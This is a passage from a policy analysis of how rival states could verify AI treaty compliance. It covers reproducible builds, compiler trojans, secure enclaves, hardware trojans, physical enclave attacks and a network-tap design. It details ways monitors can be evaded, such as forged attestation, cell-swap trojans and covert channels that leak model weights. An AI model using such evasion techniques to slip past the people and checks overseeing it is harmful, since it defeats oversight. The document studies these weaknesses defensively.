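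Attackers have tampered with software while it was being compiled. In 2020, investigators found that intruders at the American company SolarWinds had planted a program on the machine that compiled its network software. The program replaced one source file during compilation and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. Reviewing the stored source would not have revealed the change, but an independent build on a clean machine would have produced a different hash from the signed version.

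Reproducible builds also reduce how much the parties must trust each other's experts. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest builders arrive at the same hash, so a single builder can expose a substituted program by publishing a different result. For a treaty, that builder could be a small third state.

But the builders must agree on what counts as the source. In 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to a back door in a compression tool called xz. The script that activated it was in the archive the maintainers had released for others to build from, but not in the public repository where reviewers normally read the code. Anyone who built from that archive could have reproduced the infected file exactly.

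A public log helps to prevent anyone from secretly running a special version. The developers add the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read, and the machine's users refuse to send data to any program that isn't on it. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its phones. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The operator can then prove that a release is in a log of about a million entries by supplying only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If A and B compare the final hash regularly, the operator can't show them different logs or secretly delete an entry. A malicious release can still enter the log, but its hash stays there as evidence.

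### The compiler

A and B can't detect a corrupted compiler by comparing reproducible builds if they both use it, because they will get the same corrupted program and the same hash.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a program can be compromised even when its source code and its compiler's source code are both clean. An attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A reviewer would find this change in the source, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the clean source. From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the corrupted compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which still adds the password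 to the login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. He took the idea from an Air Force report on the security of an earlier operating system. He also noted that the same attack could be placed at a lower level, in the machine's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, answered the compiler part of the argument with diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and expanded in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose that B suspects the compiler C, whose source it has reviewed. B also has an unrelated compiler, T:

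- B compiles the source of C with T. The result differs from C byte for byte, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave exactly as C's source prescribes.
- B uses this result to compile the source of C again. If C is honest, the new file should be identical to C, because both came from the same source by way of compilers that behave in the same way.
- B compares the two files. If they match, C contains nothing that isn't in its source.

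If C carries Thompson's attack, the files differ, because T would not have inserted it. Wheeler tried the method on a small compiler for the C language, on the widely used GCC, and on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it detected the corruption. His dissertation also gives a formal proof that the method works under stated assumptions.

T only has to compile C's source correctly. It can be slow, and it can even contain a different attack, as long as the attack doesn't affect this compilation. C must always produce the same output from the same input. The computer, the operating system and the program that compares the files must also work correctly, at least for this task. A match shows only that C corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to review that source.

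Rival states can meet these assumptions more easily than one might expect. A can use a compiler and computer it chooses itself, and B can do the same without telling A which ones. Each then depends only on its own choice. A single attack could fool both only if it were present in two sets of tools that the rivals picked independently.

Another approach starts without a large compiler. In 2023, the developers of Guix, another free operating system, built their software from a seed of 357 bytes, which a person can check by hand. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, until, after many steps, the chain produces a modern compiler. The process still needs a running computer with its own operating system, which somebody has to trust.

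### What British reviewers found at Huawei

The longest real test of reviewing a foreign supplier's code took place in Banbury, England. British telephone companies had bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the government feared it could give Chinese intelligence hidden access. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. It paid for the centre but staffed it with security-cleared British reviewers, who had access to the source code. An oversight board led by British cybersecurity officials began publishing annual reports in 2015.

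The reviewers had trouble with step 2 of the sequence above. They could read the source code but could not show that the software in British networks was built from it. According to the board's 2018 report, a project to make four products rebuildable had so far produced only one that reviewers could repeatedly compile into the version Huawei distributed, and no British operator had yet installed it. The 2019 report attributed the problem to a build process without end-to-end integrity, outdated tools that sometimes gave different results from the same source, and poorly maintained build machines. In both years, the board could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control.

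The code was also too disorderly to review well. In the software for one mobile base station, reviewers found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, some of them old enough to have publicly known flaws. They also found more than 600 places where the program copied data with functions that don't check whether the data fits, a weakness attackers often exploit to take over a machine. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Under a treaty, however, a state that wanted to hide a back door could make it look like an ordinary mistake.

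The centre's experience is fairly strong evidence that reviewers can't add this kind of assurance afterwards to a large commercial product, even with years of access and a supplier that wants to keep its customers. It is weaker evidence about a checking program that two states design from the start to be small and reproducible. But a language model also depends on large commercial products. Much of the software that Nvidia supplies for its AI chips is closed, and the other software a model needs amounts to millions of lines of code.

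### Small programs, strict rules and proofs

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the secrets to stay safe. Shrinking it helps more than any other measure, because reviewers do not have to understand the code outside it. The checking program itself can be short, since it only has to receive two files, pass questions to the model, count correct answers and release one word.

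Strict coding rules make the remaining lines easier to judge. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten such rules for spacecraft software in 2006. They ban functions that call themselves, require a fixed upper limit on every loop, forbid programs from requesting more memory once they are running, and limit each function to about one printed page. A simple tool can check most of these rules. A program that follows them can still contain malicious code, but its author has fewer places to hide it.

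Formal verification goes further by proving that a program does what it must for every possible input. Programmers state the requirements in mathematical language and write a proof that the code meets them. A small proof checker confirms each step, so A and B don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart and has about 8,700 lines of C code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, estimated that it took about 11 person-years of work specific to seL4, or roughly 800 lines per person-year, after another 9 person-years on tools and methods. The core of Linux, which the enclave in a typical AI system uses instead, has more than 30 million lines and would take nearly 40,000 person-years at the same rate. AI tools that write proofs may since have reduced this work considerably.

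A would want a proof that the checking program doesn't leak information about the weights. The proof could show that if two different models would get the same verdict on the same questions, everything that leaves the enclave is identical for both, apart from the hashes that A has agreed to release. The output can then depend on the weights only through the verdict and those hashes.

Such a proof covers only the outputs included in its description of the machine. For example, a 2013 proof that seL4 blocks unwanted flows of information leaves out the timing of events. If one model takes longer than another to answer, the timing of the verdict reveals something about the weights. The checking program could delay the verdict until a fixed time, but the chip's power consumption would still vary. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code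 were correct. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C source.

The states also have to agree on the right property to prove, because a program can be proven free of leaks and still use a faulty scoring rule.

If a small program that has been proven correct surrounds the millions of lines of code that run the model, and controls the only way data can leave, nobody has to prove anything about those lines. This arrangement suits A better than B, because it stops the weights from leaking whatever the larger software does, but an error or a trick in that software could still make the model answer badly and so pass a test it should fail.

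### Trials with real models

OpenMined's demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the earliest of these trials, put no real secrets at risk. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, December 2024) reports that the partners ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Each organization supplied a mock version of its file so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real one. Both then reviewed the code, approved it and released the real files to an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

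Schnabl and colleagues followed the sequence more strictly in 2025. They planned to publish build instructions, so that anyone could rebuild the enclave's software, and a log of the signed results. Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's enclaves, which worked only with ordinary processors. To fit the model into memory, they compressed each weight to 4 bits.

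The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Based on the machines' prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from using ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for graphics chips could have as little as a fivefold overhead.

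Compression would be a problem for a treaty that limits models by test score. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent and the uncompressed one 58.9 percent, although a difference in how much text each could process at once contributed to the gap. If a treaty set the limit at 55 percent, the same model would comply with it when compressed but exceed it at full size. The enclave can prove that one file is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they are equally dangerous.

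Commercial services have similar limits. Slides published in 2026 by USENIX, a computing research association, describe a Google system that uses a model with 4 billion weights to analyze data in enclaves, also on ordinary processors. According to the slides, speed and memory are a significant challenge for models above 20 billion weights. Google's Private AI Compute serves the company's latest Gemini models on Google's own chips. Google at first relied on an outside auditor to confirm the service's design and left deeper independent checks for later.

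In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial had not achieved the main goal of protecting two organizations' actual secrets.

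Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, wrote that the parties could verify cryptographically that Google never saw the questions and the evaluators never saw the weights. The technical report that Trask and colleagues published in November is more cautious, and lists several gaps in the chain:

- The evaluators could not inspect all the code. The plan was to let Google hide parts of its code if the enclave confirmed that these parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. Gemini depends on Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work.
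- Nobody outside Google can reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. The source is open, and Google publishes the expected measurements.
- Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation report.

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted an arrangement in which Google owned the model under test, ran the data center, supplied the operating system and vouched for the result. State B could not accept the same arrangement in the treaty, because State A would be in Google's position and B would be relying on A's word where it most needs an independent check. The gap in the operating system looks the easiest to close, since developers can build the unsigned software reproducibly and attach the signature afterwards.

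Even under the full plan for hidden code, the code could have detected a question about weapons and given B a deliberately weak answer. Approved functions can stop the code from sending B's questions to A, but they can't prevent this.

The trial is good evidence that two organizations can put real secrets into one enclave and get a result out, but it provides little evidence about overhead or scale. Trask and colleagues report no scores, and the overhead they mention, less than 5 percent, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. The test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, or 13 such chips, and the enclave must then also protect the traffic between them. According to the paper on the 2024 pilot, the timing of this traffic could leak information about the model.

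Trask and colleagues nevertheless think the main bottleneck is people rather than machines, because legal agreements and code review take so long. Their partners in the trial were companies and institutes that wanted it to succeed.

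## Trusting the chips beneath the code

If state A has copied the secret key out of a single genuine chip, A can write an attestation report containing the hash that state B expects and sign it with that key. All of B's checks then succeed. B encrypts its questions with the public key in the report, which now belongs to A, so A can read them and forge the verdict.

A manufacturer could fake a chip without extracting a key from a real one. A chip's key counts as genuine because the manufacturer has signed a certificate for it, so whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can certify a chip that doesn't exist. A real chip whose key hasn't been copied can also contain an extra circuit that leaks data or reports false hashes.

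### Who holds the trust today

Enclaves divide control of a computation among three parties. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a cloud company runs the chip, a processor company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. This works commercially because the processor company has little to gain from helping one customer spy on another. But under a treaty, the processor company's government may be one of the rival parties.

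American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. If A is China, its weights would have to pass through a chip whose designer is subject to American law. If A offers chips from Huawei, B would have to rely on a designer subject to Chinese law.

This suspicion already affects trade. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's graphics chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. This may well be true, but a company that had built in a back door would also deny it, and outsiders can't easily check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), which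 reconstructs how Nvidia's confidential computing works, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Chip designers such as Nvidia send their layout files to a separate factory, called a foundry, so Nvidia might not know about an alteration made after it finished the design. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to these files could change a chip without the rest of the foundry noticing.

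### What imaging can find

Harack and colleagues conclude that even a state with extensive resources probably has no way to prove that an advanced chip is compliant without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all and leave the chip usable. X-rays come closest, but Dorschel and colleagues note that high-resolution X-ray imaging has so far needed a particle accelerator. In principle, a laboratory could photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it away and photograph the next, destroying the chip in the process. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so Harack and colleagues warn that testing dozens of chips doesn't clear the others.

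In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues measured how well destructive imaging works on four older chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer generations. The newest of these generations, 28 nanometers, entered mass production around 2011, and current AI chips are several generations ahead of it. The four chips tested consist mainly of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation.

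Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team member altered chip design files, because the team couldn't alter finished chips. The others then compared the files with electron microscope images of the chips, without knowing what to look for or where. They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip.

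In 24 of the 40 cases, the change replaced one cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues searched for these 24 again in the same images, using a new method that compares the positions of tiny electrical contacts instead of whole pictures. They also counted the pairs of cells that do different things but have their contacts in the same places:

| Chip generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Indistinguishable pairs |
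|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The team chose the swaps in 2023 without trying to make them hard to see, so the perfect score in 2026 is limited evidence that the method would catch a real attack. An attacker who knew the cells could choose a pair that looks identical, and the new method would miss the swap even in flawless images. In a design study, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a small 28-nanometer processor, which disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered chip.

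Puschner's team had hoped that cleaner images and better algorithms would solve the problem at 28 nanometers. Later results suggest that these would help only partly, because the cells themselves look more alike in that generation. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in newer chips, although they had only one 28-nanometer cell library to study. They also considered only attackers who swap cells. A fully malicious foundry could make subtler changes, and they see no practical defense against an unrestricted attacker.

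The number of cells is a problem too. In 2023, the team raised about one false alarm per 3,000 cells. At that rate, inspectors would have to check more than 300,000 places by hand on a chip with a billion cells.

### How many chips to destroy

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample. If someone has altered a fraction f of a large stock and inspectors pick m chips at random, each pick is unaltered with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^m.

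If 1 percent of the chips are altered, 300 inspections have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, the chance falls to about 3 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take about 30,000 inspections. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 300 inspections use up $9 million worth of chips and 30,000 use up $900 million.

Sampling can therefore catch cheating that requires many altered chips. To train a forbidden model on chips that underreport their work, for example, A would probably need thousands of them. But Harack and colleagues point out that sampling fails when one altered chip is enough. In their example, an altered chip in a group that shares unencrypted data could give an outsider access to all of that data. Stealing an attestation key also takes only one chip.

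The test of weapons knowledge runs on only a few chips, as these harder cases do, but the two states can choose the chips at random, as in nuclear inspections. Suppose the model needs 13 chips and the states draw them from a stock of 10,000. A single altered chip then has only a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in the machine. To have an even chance of getting at least one altered chip into the machine, a cheat would have to alter about 5 percent of the stock, and inspecting 60 chips would then have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

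This doesn't help if the manufacturer has altered every chip in the same way. The inspectors would then have to notice that the chips differ from the design both states reviewed. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design code as an open research problem.

As with the nuclear devices, sampling works only if the inspectors can recognize an alteration. The 2023 method found three of the six swaps at 28 nanometers. The chance of detection would therefore fall from 95 percent to roughly 48 percent (0.5 × 0.95) if a cheat picked a swap at random, and to close to zero if the cheat deliberately picked a swap the method misses.

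### Broken enclaves

Attackers who can defeat the enclave on a genuine chip don't have to alter the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had extracted attestation keys from current server processors. They needed physical access to the server and, according to SC Media, cheap off-the-shelf electronics. The security blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost at about $1,000.

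The researchers' attack, TEE.fail, works on several generations of Intel's Xeon processors, including the Xeon 6, and on AMD's equivalent technology. It also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers explained that Nvidia's system relies on an enclave in the server's main processor.

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD says the same of its own enclaves in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no fix. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gives the same response to European researchers who had found a different physical attack. As Harack and colleagues note, Nvidia had already written in 2023 that confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, was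 not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

These replies make sense for an ordinary cloud service, where the main worries are hackers and dishonest employees and the company guards its own buildings. Under a treaty, the building's owner may be the attacker. If the checking machine is in A's data center, A can give its intelligence service months alone with it, and a state can easily afford the $1,000.

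In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another flaw, which let a dishonest cloud company use software alone to read and change the protected memory on AMD's server processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack could also forge attestation reports, and the researchers put its success rate at 100 percent. Trask and colleagues' statement that the operator can do nothing except switch the machine off is therefore true only until someone finds a flaw like this one.

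AMD did fix this flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fix for the company's newest server processors to November 2025, about five months before the public disclosure. It also gives the version number that a repaired machine should report, so B could refuse to use a machine that reports an older one. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described another flaw, which could be exploited only with physical access. AMD had fixed it anyway as an extra precaution.

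Customers get such repairs because researchers report the flaws to the company. An intelligence agency that found the same flaw would have good reason to keep it secret. The published attacks therefore show only the minimum a state could do, and they already rule out relying on a current commercial enclave held by a hostile state. They are weaker evidence against an enclave in a room that neither side can enter alone, because most of them require physical access.

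### Better chips

The most direct remedy would be for the rivals to design and make the checking chips together. Each could then watch the other at every step, and the finished chips could be as fast as any on the market. But Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from companies and governments. TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets that foreign observers could learn on the factory floor. A way to monitor production without revealing them would solve much of the problem, but nobody has developed one.

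A more modest step is to design chips so that later inspection works better. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned their 28-nanometer processor without the nine types of cell that belong to indistinguishable pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent, and worsened its timing by 0.047 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Finding the pairs took about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of manual review, and is needed only once for each cell library. Of all the remedies, this one probably gives the most protection for the effort and overhead involved, as long as the foundry does nothing worse than swap cells.

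The two states could also use older chips, which are slower but easier for inspectors to image. The GeForce 8800 GTX, an Nvidia graphics card from 2006 with a 90-nanometer chip, could perform about 170 billion multiplications per second. In theory, an H100 is nearly 3,000 times faster. Training a large model on the old cards would be infeasible, but a test needs far less computing. About 130 cards could hold a model with 100 billion weights at one byte each. Answering one question at a time, they would take a little over a second per word, or just under three days for 1,000 answers of 200 words each.

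This is a best case that ignores delays between the cards. Inspecting the cards would also take a lot of work, because each main chip has 681 million transistors and the memory chips need checking too. Harack and colleagues say only that reliable imaging is possible for single-layer chips from much older generations, and they call for research into the limits of reliable imaging.

### Seals, cameras and custody

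If the states can't examine a chip thoroughly, they can at least try to prevent anyone from tampering with it. Harack and colleagues distinguish between tamper resistance, which makes hardware slower and more expensive to alter, and tamper evidence, which makes an alteration hard to hide. In a simple form of tamper evidence, an inspector puts glitter glue over a screw and photographs the random pattern, which is very hard to reproduce after someone breaks the seal. A more elaborate method uses an enclosure that can derive a secret key from tiny irregularities in its material, so drilling into it changes the key.

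Seals are cheap compared with chips, but somebody has to inspect them. Harack and colleagues consider both kinds of protection very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend time and money defeating them. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as unfinished work.

A broken seal also reveals tampering only after it has happened. B can reject a verdict from a machine that A has opened, but A may already have the questions. An enclosure can reduce this risk by erasing its keys as soon as it detects an intrusion. It must do so reliably, even during a power cut, and false alarms would destroy expensive equipment or at least put it out of service.

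Protection also has to begin before the machine reaches the data center, because a seal is useless if somebody has already altered the chip. Inspectors would have to follow the chips from the foundry through packaging, shipping and installation, then monitor the finished machine with cameras and other sensors. Harack and colleagues warn that these sensors can leak secrets. Inspectors could not feasibly do full inspections of millions of AI chips at short intervals, but they could manage a few hundred chips in a checking facility.

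Between inspections, B could send the machine a fresh random number every few seconds and require a signed reply. A would then have little time to disconnect and modify the machine unnoticed, unless it had already copied the key. Missing replies are weak evidence of tampering, though, because AI chips often fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. In a similar cluster under inspection, each failure could require an explanation and perhaps a visit.

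### A guard outside the chip

James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, to avoid having to trust the AI chip itself. They would put a separate processor next to the chip and enclose both in a tamper-protected case. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which checks the data against the agreed rules and can block violations. A back door in the AI chip could then still corrupt its calculations, but using it to send secrets out would be much harder. The rules are in software, so the states could change them without replacing the hardware.

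The second processor can be simpler and more open than the AI chip, so the states have a better chance of checking it. Harack and colleagues cite the proposal as a way to use chips built for top performance without trusting them. But an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips, and a simple processor can't examine data at that speed. A faster one would be harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can verify to lose the most speed in AI computation and in the connections between AI chips.

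Baker and colleagues treat flexHEG as a form of network tap, a device that intercepts data passing between chips. They say some taps could be added to existing AI chips, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. In 2025, they wrote that suitable taps still had to be designed and manufactured, or found among existing products, and that many verification technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. They expected that states could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip methods until this work had made substantial progress.

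### Whose machine it is

The choice of hardware also determines which state faces more risk. Security features built into A's own AI chips would give B the most detailed view of A's computing, according to Baker and colleagues. But these features depend on suppliers that B may not trust, and A may have to replace insecure chips. A also has unlimited time alone with the chips to tamper with them. A's weights are fairly safe because A controls the building and every cable out of it, but B risks exposing its questions to A and has little reason to believe the verdict.

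If B supplies the machine, B can trust the verdict more easily, but A has to load its weights into a rival's hardware. A could insist that the machine stay in A's territory without a network connection, and that A keep or destroy the machine's storage afterwards. These conditions block most of the ways the weights could leak, although A must still search for hidden transmitters and prevent B's inspectors from carrying anything away. B then has to worry that A will tamper with the machine when the inspectors leave.

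A can't undo the theft of its weights, whereas B can replace leaked questions, although any dangerous information in them has already escaped. If A has a leading model, it will therefore probably find B's hardware harder to accept than B will find A's, even though A's hardware produces the less convincing verdict.

Baker and colleagues prefer equipment that both sides have vetted, and devices added from outside can be designed for security over speed. For the analysis, they propose small trusted clusters that both states can physically secure together. A small cluster makes most of the remedies practical, including random selection, joint custody and even slow chips. But unless the states make its chips together, the cluster still depends on a factory that at least one of them may have reason to distrust.

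## Cross-checking devices when neither side trusts the other's chips

If two states can't agree on one trustworthy chip, each can bring its own. Harack and colleagues suggest that two or three independently built devices could make the same commitments to the same data, with an alarm if the results differ. Each state then relies on its own device and doesn't have to examine the other's chips. Hashes suit this arrangement because any given data have only one correct hash, so both states can see the difference if either device reports something else.

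With two devices, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. A third device could usually settle that by majority vote, but then A would only need to corrupt the third supplier to outvote B. Comparing results also doesn't catch a device that reports the correct hash but leaks a secret by some other route, so the states have to control every cable and opening through which a device could communicate.

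Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has combined these ideas in a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). The draft assumes the worst case, in which each government conspires with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world. Both states need to trust only non-digital parts that they can inspect, such as glass fibers and enclosures. The equipment should fit existing data centers and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

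B can't use enclaves to find out whether A is running a stronger model on other machines. Cankaya's devices would record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, so B could later check which model the chips were running.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the treaty lets A deploy only models that have passed the test, and a customer sends a question to A's data center. The AI chips there work in isolated groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group can reach the outside only through a monitored fiber. B supplied a network tap that copies all traffic on this fiber.

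1. The question enters, the model answers, and the answer leaves over the same fiber. The tap sees only a stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers and other customers' requests.
2. The tap divides the stream into blocks, then hashes and signs each one. It adds no time stamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Both states note when each hash arrives.
3. The hashes leave on a fiber that splits in two, so A and B receive the same ones. B receives nothing else.
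4. A hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match.
5. A keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.
6. Later, B picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room in A's data center. The room holds at least three small computer clusters. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
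7. A supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the technical details of the original computation.
8. Each cluster reassembles the question and answer, hashes the traffic, and compares the result with the hash that B chose.
9. Each cluster runs the model on the question again and checks that it produces the same answer.
10. Each cluster applies the rules of the treaty, for example by checking that the model is one that passed the test.
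11. If all the clusters agree, the result leaves the room on a split fiber to both states. When nothing is wrong, it consists only of the hashes that B chose. Otherwise, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

If A can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, A has failed the check outright. If the model gives a different answer the second time, A may have lied about the computation, or something may have broken, so the states have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the states investigate that too.

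B checks only a sample, because repeating everything would take a second data center. The chance of finding a false record depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the data center. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 daily checks would cover one request in nearly 6 million.

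But 0.1 percent of 17 billion is 17 million requests, so a day of checks that finds no cheating rules out only very large-scale cheating. If A falsifies 170,000 requests every day, B has only a 3 percent chance of catching one on a given day, but repeating the checks daily raises that to more than 99.9 percent within a year. If A falsifies only a thousand requests and then stops, B will almost certainly miss them.

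### Keeping A's secrets in

The tap handles A's traffic after A's equipment has decrypted it, so A has good reason to fear a tap that B built. A's main protection is the fiber splitter in step 3. The simplest kind is a set of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one leaves through several. It contains no software, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Even if B fully controlled the tap, A would notice any stolen data the tap sent in place of a hash, because it wouldn't match the hash A calculated.

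Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap could also be simple enough to inspect physically, since it only collects evidence while other machines do the complicated checks. The working draft doesn't rely on such inspections and treats any foreign chip as untrusted even after one.

B's tap could hide a message in tiny changes of wavelength or in the pauses between signals, which a copy of the data wouldn't reveal. A therefore installs a converter that turns the light into electrical signals and then into fresh light, which it can send at times A chooses. Because A's converter could change the hashes on the way, another splitter returns a copy of the converter's output to B's tap, which compares it with what it sent.

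B's choice of hashes enters the sealed room through a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. A also monitors the link for light traveling the wrong way.

The hashes themselves can leak information, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which gives a detailed design for the tap. AI services often send an answer to the customer one token at a time. A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so B could hash them all in advance and recognize each token from its hash. Longer messages are harder to guess, but a single Bitcoin-mining chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to find any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens per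 message, or hashing a larger group of messages together.

The sealed room needs the strictest protection, because B's cluster works directly on A's weights there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The clusters can release a result only if they all agree on it, so B's cluster can't add anything of its own. But it can block the release by deliberately giving a wrong result, and B learns one bit when nothing comes out. The two states would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they suspect an attack. They would also have to prevent B from ever taking its cluster home, because the cluster's memory has held A's weights. If B had sent secret questions into the room, B would have the same worry about A's cluster.

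### Keeping false records out

A wants to run a forbidden model without leaving evidence. It can't change a record after B has received the hash, and it doesn't know which hashes B will choose. To forge a record at the source, A would have to take control of B's tap and make it produce convincing hashes. Disabling the tap would not help, because B would notice the hashes had stopped.

A could also try to corrupt the second run of the model, which needs fast AI chips that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya would therefore put a small, simple computer in charge of each cluster's AI chips. This computer gives the chips the question and the model but withholds A's claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself. A rigged chip has no answer to copy, so it has to do the computation.

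A gains little from a forbidden model unless its results can leave the data center, but A could hide them in ordinary traffic. Network messages have the same weakness that Simmons found in digital signatures, because the sender can choose some of their contents freely. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a port number, typically from about 28,000 options, and each choice can carry nearly 15 hidden bits.

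Cankaya and colleagues propose using a device called an active warden to overwrite such numbers with random ones. If either state supplied the random numbers alone, it could hide its own messages in them, so both contribute. Suppose A commits to the digits 1011 and B to 0110. Both then reveal their digits, and the warden writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. The result is random if at least one state chose its digits at random, because both had to commit before seeing the other's choice. The warden also sends the messages at fixed times and in a fixed order, because A could otherwise hide information in the timing or the order.

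Some hidden channels remain. A could pretend that a chip had failed and send a signal through the point where its answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips would fail about 96 times a day, which would be enough to hide about 1,000 bits. The answers themselves could leak far more. If the check in step 9 tolerates small differences, A can choose among several answers that would all pass, hiding about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the whole fleet could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

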